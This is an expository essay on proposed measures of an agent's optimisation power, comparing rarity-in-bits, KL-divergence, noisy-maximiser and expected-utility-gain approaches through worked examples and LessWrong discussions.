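# Measuring optimisation power: comparing weak and strong agents that share a goal

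## The problem, the set-up and one worked example

Optimisation power is a number meant to measure how far an agent moves the world towards outcomes it prefers. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal or a chess program. Since 2008, researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and choices are, have proposed several ways to compute optimisation power, but none has become standard.

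Chess shows why one might want a measure of optimisation power. A beginner and a champion both want to win, but the champion optimises harder for that goal. The usual theory of rational choice cannot describe this difference. Under that theory, an agent has a goal only if it always picks the action with the best average result, given its beliefs. By this test neither player has the goal of winning, because the beginner leaves a queen undefended and no human, including the champion, plays perfect chess.

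The difficulty extends well beyond chess. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe expected-utility maximisation as the standard theory of rationality in artificial intelligence, but add that its prescriptions are intractable to calculate outside very restricted classes of problem. Their example is a person looking for the longest straw. The person can measure every straw in a handful, but in an enormous unsorted heap there is no obviously better method than picking straws at random until one is long enough.

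If we kept the definition but looked for another goal that the beginner does pursue perfectly, we could no longer compare the beginner with the champion, because they wouldn't share a goal. Such a goal always exists. As Ortega and colleagues remark, someone can construct an objective that any given policy (a rule for choosing actions) maximises. The beginner's would be a strange one that includes losing the queen on move twelve.

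Alternatively, one could say that the beginner maximises the chance of winning minus a penalty for the computation needed to work out the moves. Ortega and colleagues object that the agent must still maximise this new quantity perfectly, which is typically harder than maximising the original. Working out how to do so also takes computation, which needs its own penalty, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, they suppose that the agent runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee. An outside observer can then describe its choice as a trade-off between utility and computation, although the agent never reasoned about that trade-off.

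### Where the question was put

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, used an agent's preference ordering and a measure of the space of outcomes to compute how improbable a result at least as good as the agent's would be if nothing were optimising. He offered the number as a gold standard, but conceded that nobody can calculate it for most real problems. He also distinguished it from how impressive a feat looks to people. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their optimising once, when they wrote the program, whereas the program has to search afresh in every game.

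Four years later, in *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong (2012) asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether anyone had a fully defined and agreed measure. They suggested candidates, such as average performance across environments generated by random programs, but none was agreed. Armstrong worried that Yudkowsky's number measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. It could therefore be high for an AI that is nothing to fear, because its solution is vastly harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

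In the replies, Tim Tyler, a regular critic of the idea, objected that the measure leaves out computational resources, so an exhaustive search earns the highest possible score. Armstrong answered that resources already affect the score through the outcome. If someone will smash an AI within a year unless it delivers, and it spends the year on exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and so scores nothing. Tyler largely gave up that objection but insisted that somebody still has to specify the resources, since ten minutes of exhaustive search would score differently from ten years of it. Armstrong replied that the score should apply to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

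Another reader compared a subtraction problem with a logic puzzle that random guessing would solve just as often. Nobody knows a fast general method for puzzles of this type. If only the odds of succeeding by luck matter, a pocket calculator scores the same as a machine that could solve any such puzzle. The reader took this as a sign that the odds don't measure what people care about.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) returned to the question of whether optimisation might have a universal unit, as information has had since Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. In the discussion under the post, a commenter doubted that any scale could rank agents with different goals. The commenter's example was a retargetable agent, one whose utility function can be swapped while the rest of its algorithm stays the same. Suppose one copy of this agent is given an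 easy task and another an impossible one. The two could be ranked equally, because they differ only in their task, or the first could be ranked higher, because it succeeds. The commenter proposed comparing only agents with the same utility function, and then asked what it could mean for an imperfect reasoner to have one.

### Outcomes, preferences and the default

The proposals share most of their set-up. An agent chooses an action $a$, which leads to outcome $x$ with probability $p_a(x)$. The outcomes are the possible final states that the agent's choice can bring about.

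A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better but doesn't show how much better one is than another. That is enough for an agent whose every action leads to one certain outcome, but not for an agent choosing between gambles. A commenter under Armstrong's post gave the example of a trader who might be maximising dollars or the logarithm of dollars. Both kinds of trader rank all sums of money in the same order, but they choose differently when offered either 100 dollars for certain or an even chance of 10 or 500 dollars. The gamble averages 255 dollars, so the trader maximising dollars takes it. On a base-ten logarithm, the certain 100 dollars is worth 2 and the gamble averages about 1.85, so the trader maximising the logarithm refuses it.

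A utility function attaches a number $u(x)$ to every outcome so that the average settles such choices. The average is the expected utility:

$$E_a[u]=\sum_x p_a(x)\,u(x)$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The preferences determine this function only up to a shift and a positive rescaling, so $u$ and $3u+10$ describe the same agent, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Ratios of differences are the same on every scale. If the step from bad to middling is twice the step from middling to good on one scale, it is twice as large on all of them. A gain of "three units of utility" therefore means nothing until the scale is fixed, and a score that changes when ten is added to every utility depends on an arbitrary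 choice of zero point.

The last ingredient is the default distribution, or baseline, which gives the probability $p(x)$ of each outcome $x$ if the agent were absent or did not optimise. Some such baseline is necessary because good outcomes also happen without the agent's help. For example, an agent that wants the sun to rise deserves no credit when it does, because the sun would have risen anyway.

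The meaning of the default varies between proposals. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, it is a world without optimisation. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) instead use the agent's own habits, meaning the probabilities of its choices before it weighs any gains or losses. These baselines are very different for the chess beginner. If nobody plays, the game is forfeited. Random moves almost always lose, while habitual moves may keep the game even for the first ten moves.

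### Bits, KL divergence and the noisy maximiser

We can measure improbability in bits: an event of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so three heads in a row from a fair coin, with probability 1/8, carry 3 bits. Someone who draws at random until hitting a target of probability $p$ needs $1/p$ draws on average, so a 3-bit target takes an average of eight draws and a 20-bit target about a million.

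Three assumptions nearly force the measure to be logarithmic. Ortega and Braun consider the difficulty of moving from one state of information to a narrower one. They assume that the difficulty depends only on the target's probability $p$, that the difficulties of successive steps add up, and that less probable targets are harder to reach. Only a multiple of $-\log p$ satisfies all three. Their physical example is a piston that squeezes a single gas molecule into part of its box. Squeezing it into half of the box fixes one bit, and squeezing it into a quarter fixes two bits and takes twice the work. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

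Bits describe one event. To compare two whole probability distributions, for instance what an agent brings about and what would have happened by default, many proposals use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects $Q$ when the truth is $P$. The order matters: if a weighted coin lands heads three times in four, its divergence from a fair coin is about 0.19 bits, while the fair coin's divergence from it is about 0.21 bits. A coin that always lands heads diverges from a fair one by exactly 1 bit, but the fair coin's divergence from it is infinite, because tails would be infinitely surprising to an observer certain of heads.

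KL divergence is infinite whenever $P$ allows something that $Q$ rules out. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) shows three policies that all have infinite divergence from the prior, although some seem closer to it than others. A usable default therefore has to give some probability to everything the agent might achieve. By itself, KL divergence also measures only how much has changed, not whether the change was an improvement. A coin weighted towards heads and one weighted equally towards tails have the same divergence from a fair coin, whichever side the agent has bet on.

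Utility and divergence come together in the noisy maximiser, a simple model of an agent that leans towards better options without reliably taking the best. It chooses option $x$ with probability

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{\beta u(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the default probability, $\beta$ is a strength parameter and $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta=0$ the agent follows the default. As $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes a perfect maximiser, and a large negative $\beta$ gives an agent that seeks out the worst. Ortega and Braun show that this is the distribution that maximises expected utility minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the default. The strength thus sets a price: each nat of departure from the default has to bring in at least $1/\beta$ of utility, on average, to be worth making.

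*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has utility 1, missing it has utility −1, and by default the mouse goes either way equally often. A strength of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, reproduces the 0.8 exactly, because it gives getting the cheese a weight of 2 and missing it a weight of 1/2, and 2 is four fifths of the total. This strength multiplies the default odds of reaching the cheese by four, so a mouse that by default went towards the cheese one time in five would instead do so half the time.

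Adding the same number to every utility leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the constant $Z$ absorbs the shift. Doubling every utility changes the probabilities unless the strength also halves, so a strength of 0.69 has meaning only relative to a scale of utility.

An agent can behave like this without calculating any exponentials. In a procedure described by Ortega and colleagues, the agent draws options at random from the default, accepts each with a probability that rises with its utility, and stops at the first acceptance. If the mouse always accepts the direction of the cheese and accepts the other direction one time in four, it ends up at the cheese with probability 0.8. In their simulation with a million options, the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to the strength, so strength in this model is close to a measure of how much the agent searches. The utility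 achieved also rose with strength, but more and more slowly.

That is a strong assumption about how agents fall short. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that they condense every limit on deliberation into the one parameter. If a chess beginner overlooks the same knight fork in every game, the mistake is predictable, and a model of a perfect player with added noise would describe it poorly. The model is still attractive because it covers every level of competence at a given utility function. MacDermott and colleagues use noisy maximisers for this reason, so that they need not assume that only optimal agents have goals.

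### Four agents and eight outcomes

A small example is enough to show how the proposals differ. It has eight outcomes, X0 to X7, which are equally likely by default and have utilities 0 to 7. (Armstrong used nearly the same outcomes in a second post in June 2012.) Four agents face these outcomes, and all four are assumed to share the same goal.

| Agent | What it brings about | Expected utility |
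|---|---|---|
| Strong | X7, always | 7 |
| Erratic | X7 half the time, X4 half the time | 5.5 |
| Limited | X5, always | 5 |
| Random | the default: each outcome one time in eight | 3.5 |

The strong agent comes first under any sensible reading. The preference ordering alone doesn't settle whether the erratic or the limited agent did better, because the erratic agent sometimes beats X5 and sometimes falls short of it. By utility, the erratic agent is ahead by half a unit. But if the utility of X5 is raised from 5 to 5.9, the limited agent moves ahead, 5.9 to 5.5, even though the ordering is unchanged because X6 is still at 6.

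The table doesn't show why the weaker agents are weaker. The limited agent may search too little to discover X6 and X7, it may have started from a mistaken prior that makes both look unreachable, or it may lack a piece of information that the strong agent has. Its record would be the same in each case, and the same as that of a perfectly rational agent whose utility function ranks X5 highest. Only the stipulation that the agents share a goal rules out this last explanation.

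The proposals differ on whether an agent's score should take into account the computation it uses or only the result. They also differ on whose probabilities should set the baseline when two agents, or an agent and its observer, hold different beliefs. A third disagreement is whether an agent that isn't perfectly rational can have the strong agent's goal at all.

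## Measuring how rare the achieved outcome is

Yudkowsky's rarity measure needs only a preference ordering and a default distribution. We take the outcome $x$ that the agent achieved, find the default probability of doing at least as well, and convert that probability to bits:

$$R(x)=-\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as }x)$$

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky counts the outcomes at least as good as the achieved one and divides by the number of possible outcomes. mattmacdermott uses default probabilities instead, which gives the same answer when every outcome is equally likely.

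In the example with eight outcomes, only X7 itself is at least as good as X7, so achieving it scores $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Two outcomes are at least as good as X6, so achieving X6 scores $\log_2(8/2) = 2$ bits. Three are at least as good as X5, so achieving X5 scores $\log_2(8/3) \approx 1.42$ bits. An agent whose results vary gets the average of its scores.

| Agent | What it brings about | Average rarity in bits |
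|---|---|---|
| Strong | X7, always | 3 |
| Erratic | X7 half the time, X4 half the time | 2 |
| Limited | X5, always | 1.42 |
| Random | each outcome one time in eight | 1.09 |

The random agent scores above zero on average, because no outcome scores below zero and the best ones score well above it. One time in eight it brings about X7 and scores the same 3 bits as the strong agent. As a result, the limited agent beats the random agent by only 0.33 bits, about a sixth of the strong agent's lead. An agent that always brought about X4, which is in the better half of the outcomes, would score 1 bit, slightly less than the random agent's average.

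Still, the measure has two advantages. It doesn't depend on how much better one outcome is than another, so the arbitrary zero and scale of a utility function don't affect it. A trader maximising dollars and a trader maximising the logarithm of dollars get the same score if they end the day with the same sum. The measure also doesn't require looking inside the agent, so it applies as readily to natural selection as to a chess program.

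The scores also add up over independent problems. If an agent hits a target of default probability 1/4 on one problem and 1/8 on another, the default probability of hitting both is 1/32, so the joint score is 5 bits, the sum of 2 and 3. This works if doing as well means doing at least as well on each problem separately. It can fail if pairs of outcomes are ranked only by their total utility. An agent that achieves X6 in two copies of the example scores 2 bits on each, but six of the 64 possible pairs have a total utility of at least 12, the agent's total, so the joint score is only 3.42 bits.

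### Rarity as surprise

Yudkowsky interprets the number as a measure of how surprised an observer would be by such a good outcome if they believed that nothing was optimising. A very high score is then strong evidence that something was.

The ordering can't be made up after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so anyone who looks at the flips and then declares that a mind wanted exactly this sequence can claim 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that a description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the description of later events by more than its own length. For a coin that always lands heads, "always heads" already describes the flips, and adding that the coin wants to land heads only makes the description longer.

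A commenter on *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an earlier post on the same idea, worried that without a narrow prior over possible preferences, we could explain any behaviour as optimising something. Yudkowsky answered that most things worth calling optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them. An observer can therefore infer their preference ordering from early outcomes and test it on later ones.

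Another objection, from a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, is that the rarity measure repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. To judge whether an optimiser is present, we need the probability of the actual result without an optimiser, divided by its probability with one. In the commenter's example, any optimiser in some domain would achieve at least 100 bits, so a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing that well by luck is only 1 in 1,024. The commenter added that the two approaches might agree if an optimiser was equally likely to achieve any number of bits, but wanted that assumption stated.

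The objection is correct, and the example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose an observer knows that either the strong agent or no agent is at work, and sees X5. X5 scores 1.42 bits, but it proves that no agent is at work, because the strong agent never produces it. If the possible agent is instead the limited one, X5 is eight times as likely with the agent as without it, which is exactly as strong as the evidence that X7 gives for the strong agent. The ratio of probabilities helps to detect an agent, but it gives the limited and strong agents the same score, since both are perfectly predictable. Rarity is the better measure of how well an agent did once we know that it is present and what its goal is.

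### One occasion or the long run

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two machines that solve a puzzle with eight equally likely states. Both machines rank six of the states as equally bad, the seventh as better, and the eighth as best. The first machine always reaches the eighth state and scores 3 bits. The second sometimes reaches the eighth state and sometimes the seventh, where it scores 2 bits, and nobody knows how often it reaches each.

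Because scores add, even the reliable machine's score doubles to 6 bits if someone gives it the puzzle twice, although the machine hasn't become any stronger. Dividing by the number of attempts fixes this.

It doesn't help enough with the unreliable machine. Suppose that in three attempts the second machine reaches the seventh state twice and the eighth once. Its total is 7 bits, or 2.33 per attempt. If $q$ is its true chance of reaching the eighth state, its long-run average is $2+q$ bits, so a machine that succeeds nine times in ten averages 2.9 bits. But about 3% of the time, that machine would succeed exactly once in three attempts. Anyone who saw only those attempts would underrate it by more than half a bit.

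The commenter concluded that there are two quantities here. One is the optimisation exerted on a particular occasion, which is the rarity of what happened. The other is the expected optimisation of the system, averaged over what the system tends to bring about:

$$\sum_x P(x\mid\text{agent present})\,R(x)$$

The rarity $R(x)$ still uses the default distribution, in which the agent is absent. mattmacdermott uses the same average to score an action that can lead to several outcomes, and the table above also uses it.

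Expected optimisation matters when comparing agents, because on any single occasion the random agent has a one in eight chance of tying with the strong agent, and the erratic agent has a one in two chance. The commenter applied the same point to a human life. A person might add a trillion bits of order to the things they care about, but average only a million if history were rerun from their birth with irrelevant details changed. The average is easy to estimate for machines, which can be run repeatedly, but a person lives only once, so we can observe only the optimisation they actually exerted.

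### Circumstances and the number of outcomes

In his second post of June 2012, Armstrong listed several factors that change an agent's score without changing how cleverly it chooses. An idiot king outscores a brilliant peasant because the king can do more. A naive search algorithm spread across the internet outscores a much better program running on Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of the 1940s. Armstrong didn't consider this a fault, since he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances. One reader disagreed, preferring a concept of potential power that excludes properties of the rest of the world.

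A commenter on mattmacdermott's post extended the same worry with an example of two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. The commenter also noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution that makes tacos rarer in deserts would account for this, but the commenter thought that finding the right default would then be the entire problem.

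In Armstrong's next example, a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet scores higher than the same system wanting to compose one while in the Andromeda galaxy, because the first gets what it wants. The second may well be more dangerous. The score therefore reflects success at a goal, not the goal's difficulty or ambition.

He took another objection from Tim Tyler. Suppose an agent has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, and it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are ten billion possible outcomes and the agent scores 33.2 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66.4 bits for the same obvious answer. Tyler's own example was the search for the smallest prime above a million, which scores more if the permitted range ends at a trillion than at a billion.

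One of Armstrong's readers suggested, a little tentatively, that the size of the space stops mattering if we use the measure only to compare processes. For the printer this is right. Suppose a weaker agent prints 9. Ten numbers are at least as good, so it scores 29.9 bits on the small printer and 63.1 on the large one, and on both it trails the first agent by 3.3 bits. In general the difference between two results is

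$$R(x)-R(y)=\log_2\frac{P(\text{at least as good as }y)}{P(\text{at least as good as }x)}$$

Adding outcomes worse than both $x$ and $y$ shrinks the top and bottom of this fraction in the same proportion, so the difference between the two scores stays the same. But the ratio of the scores changes, so it is meaningless to claim that one agent optimises 11% more than the other.

The reply works less well for comparisons with chance. If we add eight worse outcomes to the example and make all sixteen equally likely, the strong, erratic and limited agents each gain one bit. But the random agent now draws from all sixteen, so its average rises only from 1.09 to 1.23 bits. The limited agent's lead over the random agent more than triples, to 1.18 bits, even though the limited agent does the same thing as before.

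Adding better outcomes is a more serious problem if we count outcomes, as Yudkowsky first proposed. A commenter under his post asked what happens to the calculation when some desirable situations are impossible. Suppose we add eight outcomes that are better than X7 but that nobody can bring about. X7 is then ninth best of sixteen and scores 0.83 bits, while X5 scores 0.54, so the strong agent's lead over the limited one falls from 1.58 bits to 0.29. The ranking of two agents can also change. In the original example, an agent that always brought about X6 would tie with the erratic agent at 2 bits, but with the impossible outcomes included it leads by 0.68 to 0.62. Default probabilities avoid this problem because an impossible outcome has a default probability of zero, which is a good reason to prefer them to counting.

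So requiring a shared goal and a shared set of outcomes solves the problem of the sonnet in Andromeda and, when both agents are purposeful, that of the twenty-digit printer. It doesn't solve the problem of the king and the peasant, who may both want exactly the same harvest. To compare how well they choose, we would have to put them in the same position and score both on the throne or both in the field.

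A tie on one problem is poor evidence that two agents with the same goal are equally strong, even in the same position, because the problem may be too easy for the stronger one to show its advantage. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* described a climber that always steps uphill. On a landscape with one hill, it reaches the top, as does a climber that can search a whole mountain range for the highest peak. With many hills, the first climber gets stuck on the nearest one. Yudkowsky replied that this concerns how much effort a search takes, which his measure isn't meant to capture. The commenter later suggested scoring climbers over a class of landscapes.

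### Uncertain outcomes

The erratic agent's 2 bits are an average of 3 and 1, and Armstrong doubted that any such average makes sense. He first asked whether the score behaves like entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If it did, we would average the two scores and then add one bit for not knowing which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. The erratic agent would then absurdly get 3 bits, the same score as an agent certain to achieve X7.

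Without the extra bit, the erratic agent scores the same as a certainty of X6. Armstrong then changed the utilities without changing the order. If X7 is worth ten trillion instead of 7, an even chance of X7 or X4 is far better than X6. If X6 is then raised to ten trillion minus one, the certain X6 is about twice as good as the gamble. Neither change affects the rarity scores. A reader objected that Armstrong was mixing preferences with utilities, and suggested that there might be room for two measures, one for each.

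But averaging the bits amounts to choosing a utility function. It treats the step from X6 to X7 as worth 1 bit, X4 to X5 as worth 0.42, and X0 to X1 as worth 0.19, which suits an agent that cares most about differences among the best outcomes. If the agent's real utilities run evenly from 0 to 7, as they do in the example, the averages don't reflect its goal, and the ranking by rarity can differ from the ranking by expected utility.

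*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from an AI Safety Camp project, compares two agents. The first achieves the best outcome or the third best with equal probability. The second achieves the second best with probability 0.99 and the fourth best otherwise. With eight equally likely outcomes, the first agent averages 2.21 bits and the second 1.99, but the ordering alone gives no reason to prefer either.

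An ordering can settle some comparisons between gambles. If, for every level of the ordering, one agent is at least as likely as another to reach that level or a higher one, and is more likely to for some levels, it does better whatever the utilities are. By this test the strong agent beats all the others, and the erratic agent beats the random one. The test doesn't rank the limited agent above the random one, because the limited agent never reaches X6 or X7, and the random agent reaches one or the other a quarter of the time. If X7 is valuable enough, acting at random is better than always reaching X5, so the ordering alone can't determine whether the limited agent is optimising at all.

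In both of his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky had already proposed using expected utility when outcomes are uncertain. He suggested scoring the plan instead of the result, by the fraction of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high. But it is hard to decide what counts as a possible plan. Suppose there are only eight, each bringing about a different outcome with certainty. The erratic agent has an expected utility of 5.5, which two of the eight plans match or beat, so it scores 2 bits. The limited agent scores 1.42 bits and the random agent scores 1.

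Armstrong considered including every possible gamble over the eight outcomes, all weighted equally. Far more gambles are mediocre than excellent, so the scores rise steeply. The limited agent gets about 5.4 bits and the erratic agent about 8.2, while the random agent stays at 1. The strong agent's score is infinite, because a certainty of X7 is a single point in a continuous space of gambles and every other gamble is worse. One reader replied that the infinity is harmless because nobody in the real world is ever absolutely certain. Armstrong was also uneasy because, to a Bayesian, a gamble is a state of uncertainty about which outcome will occur and shouldn't be listed as another outcome.

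A plan with higher expected utility never scores lower than one with lower expected utility, whichever plans we include in the list. Scoring plans therefore puts the agents in the right order, but only because expected utility has already ranked them. Measuring in bits adds a scale that depends on which plans are in the list.

### Optimisation as movement up an ordering

*Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) describes optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering as time passes. The ordering needn't be anybody's preference. Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, gives the examples of a space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater, where lower counts as better, and a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. He accepts that choosing between gambles requires utilities, but says the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function", because measuring how far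 a state has moved doesn't involve any such choice.

Altair calls the rarity of a single state its absolute optimisation. He too is uncomfortable with its zero point. The middle state scores 1 bit, and a randomly chosen state has an even chance of ranking above it, so in a sense a system gets 1 bit by default. He feels that the average state should score zero and the worst should score below zero. He compares the problem to voltage, which is meaningful only between two points, and prefers relative optimisation, the difference in rarity between an earlier state and a later one. If the example begins at X3, which scores 0.68 bits, the strong agent achieves 2.32 bits of relative optimisation and the limited agent achieves 0.74.

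Some systems rise or fall in the ordering on their own, so Altair proposes in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) to average the relative optimisation a system shows over a range of starting conditions, and to credit a particular history only with the difference from that average. If we treat the random agent's average of 1.09 bits as the default in the example, the strong agent scores 1.91, the erratic agent 0.91, the limited agent 0.33 and the random agent zero. The agent that always brings about X4 scores slightly below zero. Subtracting a constant makes the default score zero, but it can't change the order of the agents or the differences between their scores.

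The same draft reserves the phrase "optimisation power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Two agents that both end at X7 would then have different optimisation power if one took an hour and the other a day, although they score the same on the plain rarity measure. This definition accounts for speed but not for the rest of an agent's effort, such as the number of options it examines in an exhaustive search.

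In the comments on mattmacdermott's post, Altair defended the measure against the charge that it makes optimisation depend on the observer's ignorance. Someone who writes an optimising program knows where it will end up and so isn't surprised when it succeeds, and one commenter found it odd that this knowledge should make the program less of an optimiser. Altair answered that the measure uses how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present, whatever the observer believes. He also said that optimisation itself is movement up an ordering, and that rarity measures how much of it has happened, just as length measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is.

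The critic replied that anyone who knew everything would then never find an optimiser. Altair's answer about the imagined observer also covers this case, but it makes the score depend on what that observer would expect. In his crater example, a probe at the bottom is no surprise if we know in advance that the crater is there. It is surprising only relative to the other landscapes on which the probe might have landed.

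Altair also argued in those comments that a utility function distinguishes agents from other optimising processes, because agents have to choose between gambles. Natural selection produces mutations, some of which die out, but it never has to choose between gambles. mattmacdermott was less sure that only agents have utilities. If a ball ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, those frequencies might serve as weights, though he admitted it would be somewhat circular to derive the weights from the ball's behaviour and then use them to measure its optimisation.

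*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that nearly every environment of interest is uncertain in practice, so comparing optimisers will require numerical values anyway. It also raises a problem about time. An ordering ranks states, but one agent may be ahead early and the other ahead later. We then have to choose a moment to compare them, and a process without a natural end may have no obvious one. Since the ranks aren't numbers, we can't average them over the history either.

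Altair has continued the order-based approach at Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. He wrote all of the group's original wiki, according to his *About this wiki*. Another page, *Defining optimization*, says the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. A bottle cap is a hard case because it confines water to a tiny part of the space it could otherwise reach, yet few people would call the cap an optimiser. A commenter on Altair's toolbox draft suggested that the cap doesn't count as an optimiser because it doesn't respond when its surroundings change.

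More recent work at Dovetail has moved towards the structure of agents. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* (2026) announces January and February talks on world models, computational mechanics, the structure of robust policies and the reward hypothesis, but none on measuring optimisation. Dovetail's *Optimization* lists several kinds of optimisation strength. With only an ordering, we can record how far up it a system moved and how long that took. Measuring strength in bits, or bits per unit of time, also requires a probability measure. If the system contains a distinct optimiser, we can also measure its robustness, how easily it could be given another target, and its expected utility.

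Altair thus gives the ordering a smaller role than the slogan "no utilities needed" might suggest. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page of the wiki, explains that an ordering is enough to show that a system is moving upwards, but that showing one system is optimising more strongly than another typically requires a probability measure or even a utility function.

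## Measuring how much expected utility is gained

Rarity scores don't measure how much better one outcome is than another, so they can rank an agent above one that achieves higher expected utility. An August 2023 follow-up to mattmacdermott's post gives an example. Three outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. A reliable agent always brings about the middle one, while a gambler brings about the best half the time and the worst half the time. The reliable agent has an expected utility of 3 and the gambler 2. But the gambler averages 0.79 bits, while the reliable agent scores 0.58 because two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one.

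Rarity also misranks the default, which is to act at random. Random action has an expected utility of about 2.33, which is higher than the gambler's, and it averages 0.72 bits. By rarity, the gambler comes first, random action second and the reliable agent last, which is the reverse of their order by expected utility.

The obvious remedy is to measure the gain in expected utility over the default:

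$$E_a[u]-E_p[u]$$

Here $E_p[u]$ is the expected utility under the default distribution. In the example with eight outcomes it is 3.5, so the strong agent gains 3.5, the erratic agent 2 and the limited agent 1.5. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves these gains unchanged, but multiplying every utility by ten makes them ten times as large.

Only the ratios between the gains are the same on every scale. The strong agent, for example, always gains 1.75 times as much as the erratic agent. One reader of the 2023 posts thought these ratios were enough, and advised replacing bits with a measure that is linear in utility. The other proposals are attempts to find a natural unit, so that a score is meaningful by itself.

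### Dividing by a reference amount

In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair (2012) tried to build a measure from expected utility, long before he argued that optimisation needs only an ordering of outcomes. He imagined two agents that achieved the same utility and had the same default probability of doing better. If the second agent missed some outcomes of enormous utility, the first seems more impressive. If the second instead avoided some dreadful outcomes, it seems more impressive. A measure based on rarity gives both agents the same score in each case.

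Altair considered expected utility as it changes over time and set two main requirements. The measure should be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. A constant positive score should also make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimisers can use what they gain to improve further. The rate of change alone has the right sign, but a constant rate gives only steady growth. Dividing it by expected utility gives exponential growth, like interest at a fixed rate, but the sign is then wrong whenever expected utility is negative. He therefore divided by the absolute value:

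$$\frac{\frac{d}{dt}E[u]}{|E[u]|}$$

Altair wasn't satisfied with this formula. The absolute value seemed ad hoc to him, and the score becomes infinite as expected utility passes through zero. One commenter preferred the plain rate of change and rejected the requirement of exponential growth, because they thought exponential growth in utility should take exponentially growing optimisation power.

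A more basic problem is that the ratio depends on the zero point of utility. If we divide each of the four agents' gains by the absolute value of the default expected utility, the strong, erratic and limited agents score 1, 0.57 and 0.43. Adding ten to every utility changes these scores to 0.26, 0.15 and 0.11. Subtracting 3.5 instead makes the default expected utility zero and all three scores infinite. Percentage changes in temperature have the same defect. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees is a 100% increase in Celsius, but the same warming in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is a 36% increase.

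Altair defended himself by arguing that utility may have a natural zero after all, because nobody would say that stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car 1,002,000. He suggested that utility is zero when an optimiser has no resources, since it can't do anything without them. The commenter replied that the utility of stubbing a toe means the change from not stubbing it, which doesn't fix a zero for the whole utility function. The commenter also thought that Altair had confused the utility of the present state with the resources for improving later ones.

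The commenter preferred setting zero at what would happen if the agent didn't exist. But the default expected utility, which is the baseline we want to measure from, would then be zero, so the ratio would be undefined. A later post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, describes Altair's attempt as promising but inconclusive.

Another of Altair's commenters proposed measuring the gain over the average of everything the agent could have done. An AI that acts only through a one-gigabit network connection can send any of $2^{10^9}$ signals each second, and the baseline would treat them all as equally likely. This baseline separates optimisation from physical power. A person with damaged nerves in the arm does not score lower on this measure, because no signal from the brain could have raised the arm.

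Altair objected that natural selection and forest fires have no clear set of outputs. He also pointed out that random outputs can be much worse than inaction. For example, a car given random control signals jerks about and hits things, while a car given no signals sits still. The commenter thought a car steered with zero intelligence would behave like the jerking one. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* leaves the choice of baseline open by comparing agents with a reference agent, which may be one that does nothing.

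A third commenter suggested removing the unit by dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. The standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Rescaling utility multiplies the gain and the standard deviation by the same factor, and shifting utility changes neither, so the score stays the same. If the agents choose among eight actions that each lead to a different outcome, the standard deviation is 2.29, and the strong agent scores 1.53, the erratic agent 0.87 and the limited agent 0.65.

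We can also divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the agent's share of the possible gain:

$$\frac{E_a[u]-E_p[u]}{u_{\max}-E_p[u]}$$

Here $u_{\max}$ is the utility of the best outcome. The strong agent achieves all of the possible gain, the erratic agent 0.57 of it and the limited agent 0.43. A commenter on *What is optimization power, formally?* suggested the closely related idea of regret, which is the payoff of the best strategy minus the payoff of the strategy used. The erratic agent's regret is 1.5 out of a possible gain of 3.5, so it misses 0.43 of that gain and achieves the other 0.57.

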